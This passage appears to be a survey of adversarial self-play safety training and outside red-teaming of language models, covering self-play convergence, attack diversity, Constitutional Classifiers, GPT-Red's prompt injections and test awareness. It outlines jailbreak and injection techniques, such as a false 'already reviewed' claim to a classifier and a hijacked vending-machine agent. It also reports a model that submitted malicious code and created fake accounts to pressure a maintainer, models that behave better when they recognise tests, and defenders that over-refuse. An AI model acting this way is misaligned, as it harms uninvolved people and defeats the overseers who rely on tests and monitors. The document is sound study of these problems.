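Liu and colleagues also ran X-Teaming, an attack that plans a conversation over several messages. Self-play training of Qwen2.5-7B had cut the success rate of the stored DAN prompts from 39.0% to 5.0%, but it cut X-Teaming's only from 88% to 80%. The defender had trained on single messages, and its resistance barely carried over to conversations. It carried over better in a Llama model, where X-Teaming's success rate fell from 76% to 42%.

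In-loop scores were even less informative when Liu and colleagues trained a defender on a fixed set of attacks for comparison. It soon gave almost no harmful answers to those attacks. But in one pair of Llama defenders, attacks from WildJailbreak still succeeded 43.2% of the time against the one trained on fixed attacks, compared with 24.0% against the one trained by self-play.

### The equilibrium guarantee

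Liu and colleagues justified training the attacker and defender together by proving that the defender answers every possible prompt safely at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy.

In the theorem's game, the attacker sends a prompt *x* and the defender gives an answer *y*. The defender scores *r*(*x*, *y*), between −1 and 1, and the attacker scores −*r*(*x*, *y*). An unsafe answer scores −1 and a safe answer scores at least 0. The defender can always refuse, which scores 0.

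The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that at equilibrium the defender answers some prompt *x*₀ unsafely.
2. The attacker could send *x*₀ every time, and the defender would then score −1.
3. At equilibrium the attacker has nothing to gain by switching, so the defender's average score must already be −1.
4. The defender could raise its score to 0 by refusing everything. It can therefore gain by changing its strategy, so this was not an equilibrium.

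The theorem covers prompts the attacker never sends, which no finite test set could do. But "safe" means safe according to the judge, so the theorem does not rule out a defender that exploits the judge's mistakes.

The proof also assumes the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt, whereas language models choose their words partly at random. If a safe answer to some prompt scores 0.5 and the defender answers unsafely a quarter of the time, its average score is 0.125, which is still positive, so there is no contradiction. The proof still works when no safe answer to a request scores above 0, because any chance of an unsafe answer then makes the average negative.

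A real training run can at best come close to an equilibrium. Suppose that neither side could gain more than ε by changing its strategy. The defender could score 0 by refusing everything, so its average must be at least −ε. The attacker could lower that average by at most another ε by always sending the same prompt, so the defender averages at least −2ε on every prompt. For requests where safe answers score 0, the defender therefore answers unsafely at most 2ε of the time, or 10% if ε is 0.05.

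This makes the guarantee more realistic, but a team cannot measure ε without the best possible attacker, and a flat reward curve cannot replace that measurement.

### Always refusing is also an equilibrium

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, pointed out that a useless defender can also satisfy the theorem. If the attacker sends only malicious requests, to which no answer scores above 0, a defender that refuses everything scores 0 and cannot do better. Since a refusal scores 0 whatever the prompt, the attacker cannot do better either, and the pair is at equilibrium.

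An ideal defender, which handles malicious requests safely and answers every harmless request as helpfully as possible, would also score 0. The attacker would still send only malicious requests, because a harmless one would earn the defender points. Since both defenders would receive the same prompts and get the same score, training would not favor the useful one. Proof that training had reached an equilibrium would therefore not show that the defender was worth using.

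This criticism applies more to the theorem than to Liu and colleagues' actual training. Half of their starting requests were harmless, and half of those reached the defender without passing through the attacker. The defender lost reward for refusing them. A defender that refused everything could therefore earn more reward by answering the harmless requests, so it would not be at equilibrium in that game.

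Milder over-refusal still occurred. Liu and colleagues trained one version of a Llama model without private reasoning or extra examples of ordinary conversation. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against it 6.2% of the time, compared with 24.0% for the main version. But it answered only 47.0% of harmless prompts that resembled attacks, compared with 80.6% for the main version and 99.2% for the original model. A team that stopped at the lowest attack success rate would have picked this version despite its over-refusal.

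### When both roles share their weights

La Malfa and colleagues also argued that one model cannot put enough pressure on itself. Let θ stand for the shared weights, π(*x*) for the probability that the model writes prompt *x* as attacker, and π(*y* | *x*) for the probability that it gives answer *y* as defender. The gradient ∇ log π is the direction in which to change the weights to make an output more likely. The defender's update reinforces answers that score well, and the attacker's reinforces prompts on which the defender scores badly. Added together, they give

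update = average of *r*(*x*, *y*) × [∇ log π(*y* | *x*) − ∇ log π(*x*)]

If the defender resists an attack, the score is positive, so the first term (the defender's) makes the safe answer more likely and the second (the attacker's) makes the attack less likely. If the attack succeeds, the score is negative, so the first term makes the harmful answer less likely and the second makes the prompt that produced it more likely.

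Each term leaves out the update's effect on the other role's output. If the update included those effects, the two sides' gradients would cancel exactly, because one side's gain is the other's loss.

With separate models, each term changes only its own model. With shared weights, a step that improves the defender also changes the attacker. For a small defender step of size η, La Malfa and colleagues approximate the change in the attacker's objective as

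change ≈ η × (∇*J*_A · ∇*J*_D)

where *J*_A and *J*_D are the attacker's and defender's objectives. The dot product is positive if the two gradients point in similar directions and negative if they point in opposing ones.

Suppose, for example, the two roles' updates are equally large and point 120 degrees apart. Their sum moves each role only half as far in its own direction as its update would alone. At 180 degrees the updates cancel, and the reward curves go flat even though both roles still have more to learn. La Malfa and colleagues think shared training drifts towards "self-consistency", in which the model avoids attacks that it already resists and stops looking for stronger ones.

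The derivation shows that the two roles can interfere, but it does not give the angle between their updates in a real model. Any attacker also learns to drop attacks that fail, whether or not it shares weights with the defender. The roles receive different instructions, so the same weights can behave differently in each. Liu and colleagues scaled the rewards separately for each role, which they found critical for a single model to learn both.

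In one of the eight versions that Liu and colleagues trained, the attacker sometimes refused to write attacks after about 200 steps. They welcomed this as an extra safeguard, but it would mislead a convergence check, because attack success would fall when the attacker refused. However, attacks became more varied during self-play training, so the defender was evidently still under pressure in those runs. Attacks became less varied when the attacker trained against a fixed defender.

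### Separate adapters and cross-play

La Malfa and colleagues' remedy, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), freezes the original model and trains two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. One adapter is active when the model attacks and the other when it defends, so training one role cannot change the other's weights. For a 14-billion-parameter model, their largest adapters added about 2% to the number of weights.

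To compare the attackers, each one rewrote 100 harmful requests, and GPT-5.4 judged the target model's answers. The targets were the original model and then the defender trained with the rival method.

| Attacker | Success against the original model | Success against the rival method's defender |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, 3B | 18% | 6% |
| ABS, 3B | 35% | 17% |
| Self-RedTeam, 7B | 9% | 6% |
| ABS, 7B | 24% | 18% |

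The middle column compares the attackers fairly because they had the same target, and it supports the claim that separate weights produce stronger attackers. The last column is harder to interpret because ABS attackers faced Self-RedTeam defenders and vice versa, so a difference could come from the attackers or the defenders. Testing each attacker against both defenders would separate the two explanations.

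Stronger attackers did not always produce stronger defenders. At 3 billion parameters, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 72.1% of the time against the ABS defender and 88.5% against Self-RedTeam's. At 7 billion, results were mixed across benchmarks, and at 14 billion the Self-RedTeam defender did better on most attack tests. If a loss of attack pressure were the main problem with shared models, separate adapters should have helped at every size. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of separating attacker and defender, because Self-RedTeam retrains the whole model while ABS trains only small adapters.

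Some ABS runs collapsed into nonsense, typically a string of exclamation marks. A judge that scores only harm would probably rate such output as safe, so a broken defender could also have an attack success rate near zero.

Reported results for Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5-7B vary so much that they complicate any comparison:

| Source | WildJailbreak, before and after training | DAN, before and after training |
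|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, self-play only | 86.4% → 33.4% | 39.0% → 5.0% |
| Liu and colleagues, with conversation examples | 86.4% → 48.4% | 39.0% → 21.7% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 85.9% → 41.1% | 39.3% → 36.6% |
| La Malfa and colleagues | 89.7% → 72.6% | 61.3% → 42.3% |

On WildJailbreak, the sources report nearly the same results for the original model, but their results for the trained model differ by up to 39 points. Differences in training variants, saved versions and test settings may all contribute. A plateau in one run is therefore poor evidence of how safe a model the method would produce in another.

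### Did CHASE converge?

CHASE uses separate models to attack and defend, and runs in separate rounds. Its three rounds cut the average harm score on five held-out attack methods by 0.207, 0.110 and 0.047, and Markasserithodi and colleagues interpreted these shrinking gains as convergence.

But a score that cannot go below zero will show shrinking gains even if every round removes the same share of the remaining harm. At 40% per round, the score would have fallen from 0.479 to 0.287, 0.172 and 0.103, close to the actual 0.272, 0.162 and 0.115. The actual reductions were 43%, 40% and 29%, so the only sign of a slowdown comes from a single round, the last.

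The average also hides differences between the attacks. Averaged over the two sets of requests, BeaverTails and JailbreakBench, the harm scores were:

| Attack method | Original model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (rewrites after each refusal) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| TAP (searches a tree of rewrites) | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| AutoDAN (mutates and selects prompts) | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
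| PAP (uses persuasion) | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

In the third round, the scores of the first four methods fell by another 28% to 39%, which does not look like a plateau. The score for translation rose in the first round and hardly changed in the next two, remaining above its starting point. The increase came from JailbreakBench, where the refusal rate for translated requests fell from 92% with the original model to 77% with the first-round defender.

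PAIR was much more effective when it could adapt to the defender. Markasserithodi and colleagues replayed stored PAIR prompts from JailbreakBench against the first-round defender, and none succeeded. When they ran PAIR live on JailbreakBench requests, the defender refused only 11% of the time. The two tests used different judges and definitions of success, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

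### More successful attacks, less harmful answers

CHASE's own attacker got past the defender more often each round, while the answers it obtained became less harmful. The harm score is the share of requests the defender does not refuse, multiplied by the quality of its answers. Quality is the average of how convincing and how specific the answers are, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Requests | Round | Not refused | Quality of answers | Harm score |
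|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 1 | 52% | 0.94 | 0.487 |
| BeaverTails | 2 | 69% | 0.24 | 0.167 |
| BeaverTails | 3 | 82% | 0.16 | 0.128 |
| JailbreakBench | 1 | 50% | 0.91 | 0.455 |
| JailbreakBench | 2 | 55% | 0.57 | 0.311 |
| JailbreakBench | 3 | 70% | 0.44 | 0.306 |

The harm score on JailbreakBench barely changed in the last round because the rise in answers almost cancelled the fall in quality. A team watching only that score would see a plateau, even though both sides' behaviour was still changing.

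Markasserithodi and colleagues conclude that the attacker can no longer get past the defender while preserving the harmful intent. That would mean the defender has improved, but the attacker may also have become weaker, for example by drifting towards milder prompts that the defender is right to answer. Running the third-round attacker against the original model would help to distinguish these explanations. If its harm score there were still as high as the first-round attacker's, the defender's improvement would explain the result.

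A loss of general ability could also lower the harm score, since a less capable model writes less convincing and less specific answers. After the first round, the defender's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten, fell from 7.42 to 5.50. Most of the loss came from mathematics, science and the humanities, while scores for coding and extracting information from text changed little.

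In PAIR's results on BeaverTails, the refusal rate rose from 8% to 47% between the original model and the third round, and the quality of the remaining answers fell from 0.68 to 0.41. The two changes contributed about equally to the fall in the harm score. The increase in refusals reflects the safety training, but the drop in quality could come from caution, lost ability or both.

Markasserithodi and colleagues report safety results for three rounds but MT-Bench and over-refusal results only for the first, so readers can't tell whether the last two rounds were worth any loss in usefulness.

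### Measuring attack diversity

An attacker in a training loop can look strong while relying on one trick. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that AdvGRPO's attackers came to use only a narrow set of framings, which they suggest may explain why the finished defenders still struggled with the DAN prompts.

They measured diversity in two ways. Self-BLEU compares wording by checking how many short word sequences each attack shares with the others, so a lower score means more variety. Embedding distance compares meaning. A separate model converts each attack into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and attacks with similar meanings get similar lists. If *e*ᵢ is the embedding of attack *i*, then

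diversity = average over all pairs of [1 − cos(*e*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ)]

The collapse follows from AdvGRPO's use of GRPO, a training method that samples several attacks on the same request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A framing that already works becomes more likely, and the attacker gets no extra reward for finding a second one. If every attack in a group gets the same score, the attacker learns nothing from that group, which is a form of disengagement.

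Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies that act on entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the attacker's next word is. One added a bonus when entropy fell too low. The other, OPEFO, rebalanced the updates to keep entropy steady. The team trained three attackers for 200 steps each and sampled eight attacks per test request.

| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
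| Attack success | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Embedding distance (higher is more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus improved both diversity scores but lowered attack success by ten points. Bullwinkel and colleagues read the attacks and found that the extra variety was superficial. With either no remedy or OPEFO, the attacker nearly always presented the request as fiction. With the bonus, it also used professional settings, but it still relied on an innocent-looking scenario. A slightly larger bonus made the attacks incoherent.

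Measures of variety in wording and in meaning can also give opposite results. At 3 billion parameters, the ABS attacks overlapped less in wording than Self-RedTeam's (0.714 against 0.785 on Self-BLEU), but they were slightly closer in meaning. The ABS attacks were also about four times as long.

Averaging over pairs can also make an attacker with two tricks appear more varied than one with eight. Suppose an attacker writes four near-copies of each of two attacks, and the two attacks are 0.6 apart. The average distance over all 28 pairs is about 0.34. Eight different attacks, all 0.3 apart from one another, average only 0.30.

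Labelling attacks by strategy avoids this. If *p*ᵢ is the share of attacks that use strategy *i*, the effective number of strategies is 1/Σ*p*ᵢ². Eight equally common strategies give 8, and two give 2. If seven of eight attacks use one strategy and the eighth uses another, the result is 1.3. The number depends on how finely the team divides its categories, so the team has to use the same categories in every round.

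### Using diversity as a convergence check

The diversity of the attacker's strategies helps explain why attack success has levelled off. If attack success is low and flat while the attacker still tries many strategies, the defender has probably learned to handle a range of them. If success is low and flat but diversity has fallen, the attacker may be stuck, and the team should restart it or reward it for new strategies before considering stopping. High attack success with falling diversity suggests that the attacker has found one strategy that the defender hasn't yet learned to block.

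The measurements have to use the same requests each time, or a change in the requests could look like a change in the attacker. Liu and colleagues set aside 100 requests and measured the diversity of the resulting attacks every ten steps. A team should also leave out attacks that no longer contain a harmful request, because incoherent text can score high on diversity.

*DACE* (2026) builds diversity into training by rewarding the attacker for using different strategies. It also replays earlier attacks to the defender and defines a statistic for forgetting:

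*F* = average of [success rate now − success rate then], over attacks saved at the earlier time

If *F* exceeds the team's chosen tolerance, the defender has become more vulnerable to its old attackers. For example, if saved attacks succeeded 5% of the time in round 2 and 12% in round 4, *F* is 7 percentage points, which exceeds a tolerance of 3.

*F* is an average, so it can stay at zero while one kind of attack starts working again and another works less often. A team should therefore calculate it separately for each strategy. If the defender trains on the same saved attacks, *F* also becomes an in-loop score.

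Even an attacker that produces varied attacks tries only the strategies it is able to find. A measure of surface variety could have scored the Go attackers' many versions of the cyclic attack as diverse, even though they all relied on the same basic strategy.

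## Red teams kept outside the training loop, 2025 and 2026

A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. If developers train a model on the red team's attacks, that team's later results become in-loop scores, so developers also need testers outside the loop. In 2025 and 2026, these testers included government agencies, private red-teaming organisations and members of the public competing for prizes.

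### Four degrees of independence

A developer can call a test "held-out" if anything in it is new. How much the result shows depends on which parts are new.

| Test | What differs from training | Problem it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| New scenarios | The tasks or requests, but not the attacker | The defender has memorised particular scenarios |
| New attack method | The technique | The defender has learned to resist only one family of attacks |
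| Fresh attacker | The attacker, newly trained against the frozen defender | The old attacker was stuck |
| Outside people | The testers, their ideas and their reasons for testing | The developer has overlooked a whole kind of attack |

Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attackers defeat most defences that look strong on fixed tests. A new attacker can adapt, as new attackers did in Go. But if the developer trains it, it will probably start from the same language model as the old attacker, be trained to find failures that the same team defined, and be scored by the same judge. Outside red teamers may share none of these constraints, and they have their own reasons to succeed, such as prize money or national security.

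An independent tester who spends only an afternoon may find less than a well-trained attacker inside the company, so a test result means little without some measure of the effort that went into it.

### Two tests of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports two large tests by outside people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had built a defence from two classifiers, one that screens users' prompts and one that screens the model's answers. The company wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, which allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude then generated training examples from the list, some of them translated or rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks.

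The testers were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to a whole set of forbidden questions. Anthropic worries most about these because it expects that someone building a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months.

| | Test of the prototype | Public demo of an updated system |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Two months | Seven days |
| Testers counted | 183 | 339 |
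| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks found | None | One |

The two results do not show that the updated system was weaker. The testers faced different systems, because the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical and the update corrected most of that. They also faced different questions, and the demo testers had an automatic grader that showed whether an answer was detailed enough to pass. The difference could also be due to chance. If testers find a universal jailbreak once every 3,700 hours on average, they have about a 44% chance of finding none in 3,000 hours.

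The prototype may have given some harmful answers even though the result was "none", because a jailbreak counted only if a tester got all ten answers with a single method.

The demo also shows that failures can appear late. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. One had a universal jailbreak, one had a method that Anthropic considered borderline, and two used several methods. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic estimates that the four participants each needed at least 33 hours and averaged 50. A test that gave each person ten hours would probably have missed all four successes.

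Rewards influence what outside testers look for. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports a total payout of $55,000 to the four testers. The answers they obtained usually contained less detail than an unprotected model would have given, but Anthropic thinks this is largely because the testers moved to the next question as soon as they passed one. The demo therefore gives little evidence of how much a more patient attacker could have extracted.

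Anthropic's later bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for reported weaknesses, with up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. At 50 hours of work, that is $520 an hour. The offer works only while nobody else pays more, and Anthropic planned to watch black markets for higher prices.

The system that Anthropic prepared for release in May 2025 used smaller classifiers and aimed to block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic warned that the earlier results did not guarantee that this system would be as robust. It blocked 98.3% of a set of successful attacks saved from earlier testing, compared with 93.1% for the earlier system that had withstood thousands of hours of red teaming. That is encouraging, but people can adapt their attacks to a new classifier, and a test on saved attacks does not measure how well the system would hold up when they do.

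### Government testers and successive versions

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested several versions of the classifiers, both before and after release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that they had models with no safeguards, partial safeguards and full safeguards, so they could develop an attack on an easy target and then refine it against harder ones. They also had the classifiers' scores and a list of known weaknesses.

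Some of the testers' findings led to simple patches. For example, an attacker could get past an early classifier by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content. Another finding, a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges, led Anthropic to restructure the safeguards to stop the whole class of attack. The testers later built an automated system that improved a weak jailbreak step by step until it was effective and universal.

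When a developer fixes the problems that outside testers find and sends them the next version, the testers become the attacker in a slower safety-training loop. Their old attacks are no longer held out, but new ones remain informative because the developer doesn't control what they try next. Testers who return for every version can still get stuck in their habits, as any attacker can. Bringing in new people from time to time would guard against that.

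OpenAI used similar rounds of testing for GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity misuse in every round, often within hours. The jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak AISI had reported by launch, but AISI expects further testing to reveal similar ones.

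OpenAI's own automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, had given more reassuring results. With the best jailbreak it found, the model solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks when the safeguards were not blocking anything, almost the same as its usual 83.6%. With the safeguards on, it solved 10.0%, and after OpenAI strengthened them, it solved none. That last result applies only to that jailbreak, so a developer who stopped there would have missed whatever AISI found later.

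Unlike real attackers, AISI could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, the exact wording of the policy and the classifiers' labels. "Within hours" is therefore a pessimistic estimate of how long an ordinary attacker would need. That figure also can't be compared with the 50 hours in Anthropic's demo, where participants had less information and asked about chemical weapons.

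A fair comparison would give testers the same access and tasks for each version. The hours they needed to find a universal jailbreak would then measure robustness in human effort, as the Go research measured it in attacker compute. An increase in hours from one version to the next would indicate progress, even if testers eventually broke every version.

Four private organisations also tested GPT-5.6's safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI says it addressed all their findings before launch. OpenAI prefers testers it has worked with before because they already know its systems. But an organisation that hopes for more work has different incentives from an outsider competing for a prize, and the developer may already know its methods.

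Automated attacks from outside the training loop are also improving. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a defence that passed its tests in January might have failed the same kind of test in March.

### What GPT-Red's numbers measure

*GPT-Red* describes an attacker that OpenAI trained mainly to find prompt injections. Indirect injections appear in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page. In a direct injection, the attacker tries to override higher-priority instructions by writing to the model in the chat.

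OpenAI trained an attacker, GPT-Red, alongside a varied group of defenders through self-play. Each scenario specified which part of the environment GPT-Red controlled and what counted as a successful attack. GPT-Red earned rewards for causing valid failures. The defenders earned rewards for resisting attacks while completing their original tasks, which discouraged them from refusing everything. After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to generate injections for GPT-5.6's training.

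GPT-Red's two best-known results concern different models. In scenarios outside its training, it found successful indirect injections against GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers. Only 0.05% of its direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model.

| Result | Defender | Degree of independence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red succeeds in 84% of scenarios | GPT-5.1 | Close to a fresh attacker |
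| People succeed in 13% of scenarios | GPT-5.1 | Human testers outside the loop |
| GPT-Red succeeds in 0.05% of attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol | New scenarios only |
| AISI finds universal jailbreaks in every round | GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards | Outside people |

The 84% mainly measures the attacker. OpenAI began training its production models against GPT-Red's predecessors with GPT-5.3, so GPT-5.1 had not been trained to resist them. The human testers did much worse, and a developer who relied on them alone would have thought GPT-5.1 far safer than it was.

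GPT-Red's attacks could also carry over to a real system. It practised on a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office and then attacked the live agent. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order.

The 0.05% measures how well GPT-5.6 Sol resists an attacker whose methods it had trained on. Because the test environments were new, the result is good evidence that the model had not simply memorised its training scenarios, but it is weak evidence of how the model would handle other attackers. To learn more, OpenAI could freeze GPT-5.6 Sol and train GPT-Red further against it, or train a new attacker from a different starting point. In Go, doing this revealed weaknesses that previous attackers had missed.

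The two figures also cannot be compared directly, because the 84% is a share of scenarios and the 0.05% is a share of individual attempts.

Averages over all attempts can hide attacks that succeed much more often than the rest. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that GPT-Red's strongest attacks succeed just under 23% of the time against GPT-5.6, down from over 90% against GPT-5. One class of attack, which passes off false reasoning as the model's own, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and still succeeds up to 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. These are large improvements, but the remaining risk is much greater than the 0.05% figure implies.

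Results on known attacks also vary. In OpenAI's test of injections through connected apps, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored the maximum of 1.000, so the test can no longer detect progress. On a harder version that uses search and function calls, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910, lower than the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra, which scored 0.946.

The outside tests in the system card do not settle how well GPT-5.6 Sol resists injections. AISI's jailbreaks involve a user who wants harmful help, whereas an indirect injection targets a user who has done nothing wrong, so AISI's results neither confirm nor contradict the 0.05%. An equivalent test would give outside testers the same kinds of scenario as GPT-Red and pay them for each one in which their attack succeeded.

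### When a model recognises the test

Even a very independent attacker can produce misleading results if the defender recognises the test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations when it suspects nothing, and never when it recognises a test. In this invented example, it gets better at recognising tests over three rounds:

| Round | Share of tests recognised | Measured failure rate | Failure rate in real use |
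|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 8% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 90% | 1% | 10% |

The measured rate falls by seven-eighths, but the model is no safer. A safety-training loop might cause this because it rewards good behaviour in artificial scenarios, and a model could learn to behave well only when it detects signs that a scenario is artificial.

Developers check the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognizes a test. OpenAI also tracks a broader behavior it calls metagaming, in which the model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI compares the tests where this happens with the tests the model saw during training.

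These measurements are hard to interpret. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. However, OpenAI found slightly more metagaming in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5 on its own tests. Even a clear fall would be ambiguous, because a model may notice tests less often or just mention them less often. Recognizing a test also does not always help a model pass it. In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completely misunderstood the test's purpose in about 70% of samples.

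A model can also behave worse because it treats its situation as simulated. In July 2026 UK AISI tasked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most serious case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted.

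In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the task in simulations for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model thought the situation was fake. In this case, excusing misbehaviour for that reason would have meant excusing actions that reached real people.

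Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but more often said they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement. The attack rate alone cannot settle this. An improvement from training should carry over to real use, but one from test awareness could disappear there.

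More realistic tests reduce the problem. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describe scenarios that models could not reliably tell apart from real use, though they still list test awareness as a limitation. OpenAI goes a step further by starting from real conversations:

1. Take past ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, from users who allow this use of their data.
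2. Remove the final answer and have the new model write its own.
3. Have an automatic judge label the new answers for harmful content or other misbehaviour.
4. Compare the rates with those from the same procedure applied to the previous model.

GPT-5.6 Sol showed very little metagaming in these conversations. When OpenAI used the method to reproduce GPT-5.5's known rates of disallowed content, the typical error was a factor of 1.2. The method estimates everyday failure rates well, but it is much less informative about resistance to an attacker who adapts, which is an important limit for a safety-training loop. Few ordinary users are skilled attackers, and any attacks in the old conversations targeted the old model.

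### METR's review of a lab's evidence

Outsiders can also examine a developer's argument that its models are safe, without attacking the models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions.

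METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. That doubt matters more than the agreement, because passing a test is no reason to stop training if a dangerous model would get the same result. Limited capability will also stop being a reason for confidence as models improve.

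Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". It bases this on four arguments, which draw on experience with earlier models, training processes designed to be adversarial, the training of the current models, and direct tests of their alignment. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support a stronger conclusion if they would fail for different reasons. But Anthropic acknowledges that test awareness may be more common than it believes, and this could undermine both the direct tests and the experience with earlier models.

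METR's evidence was limited because its reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". The internal report included examples missing from the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

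More access can make it harder for readers to check the conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addressed a separate question, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and METR had much more access for it. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and which findings depended on the redacted evidence, but readers had to trust its judgement on the rest.

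### A gate before release, or testing without end

Developers can use outside tests as a gate, to decide whether to release a model, or they can keep running the tests for as long as people use it. The best argument for a gate is that some failures cannot be repaired after release. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them when someone finds a jailbreak, and a single dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm. A gate also gives companies a strong reason to fix a problem, because the launch depends on the fix.

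A gate needs a standard that a model can meet. If OpenAI had required AISI to find no universal jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 would have failed every round up to launch. Anthropic's standard for its classifiers was "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to harm, and Anthropic said it could not set a precise numerical target. That standard is realistic, but it leaves the company a lot of room to decide that it has done enough. Setting a minimum number of hours for testers with agreed access would reduce that room.

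The case for testing without end is strongest when the company controls the model and can repair it quickly. Anthropic tried a quick repair using about 16,000 prompts from its red-teaming data. It trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half, and the success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, although deployment could take days. Wrongly blocked requests on one set of biology questions also rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The people who wrote the later prompts had not seen the new classifier, so the result doesn't show how long the repair would last.

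Anthropic expected effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most 10 to 20 percent of days. With five-day repairs, new jailbreaks could appear no more than once every 25 to 50 days for that to hold. Since Anthropic expects a weapon-builder to need help for weeks or months, short gaps in protection may be tolerable. The calculation leaves out jailbreaks that their finders keep secret, and the argument for tolerating short gaps fails if an attacker needs only a few answers.

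For models that stay on a company's servers, continued testing is the better protection against attacks not yet invented. The gate is still necessary for harms that later repairs cannot undo, and for published weights it is the only chance to act. A company also has to repeat it when the system changes. Anthropic committed to reviewing its safeguards at least once a year, and before releasing a significantly different model or offering a new form of access such as fine-tuning. It also promised to act within 30 days if it learned of a change that could seriously weaken its case. Without such a commitment, a company could keep testing and never have to act on the results.

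## AI agents that run the safety-improvement loop, 2026

In the loops described so far, people decided how to train the defender, while models searched for attacks and wrote training data. In 2026, researchers began to let AI agents choose the training method too. An agent reads the results of earlier attempts, writes a new training program, trains a copy of the defender, checks the score and tries again. A small team of agents can make 150 attempts in two days.

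With that many attempts, agents can overfit a development test (the test they use to compare versions) just by picking the version that scores highest, which is the inflated-winner problem on a larger scale. If 150 versions of a defender each behaved properly on exactly half of all possible questions, the highest scorer on a 200-question test would still get about 59% on average.

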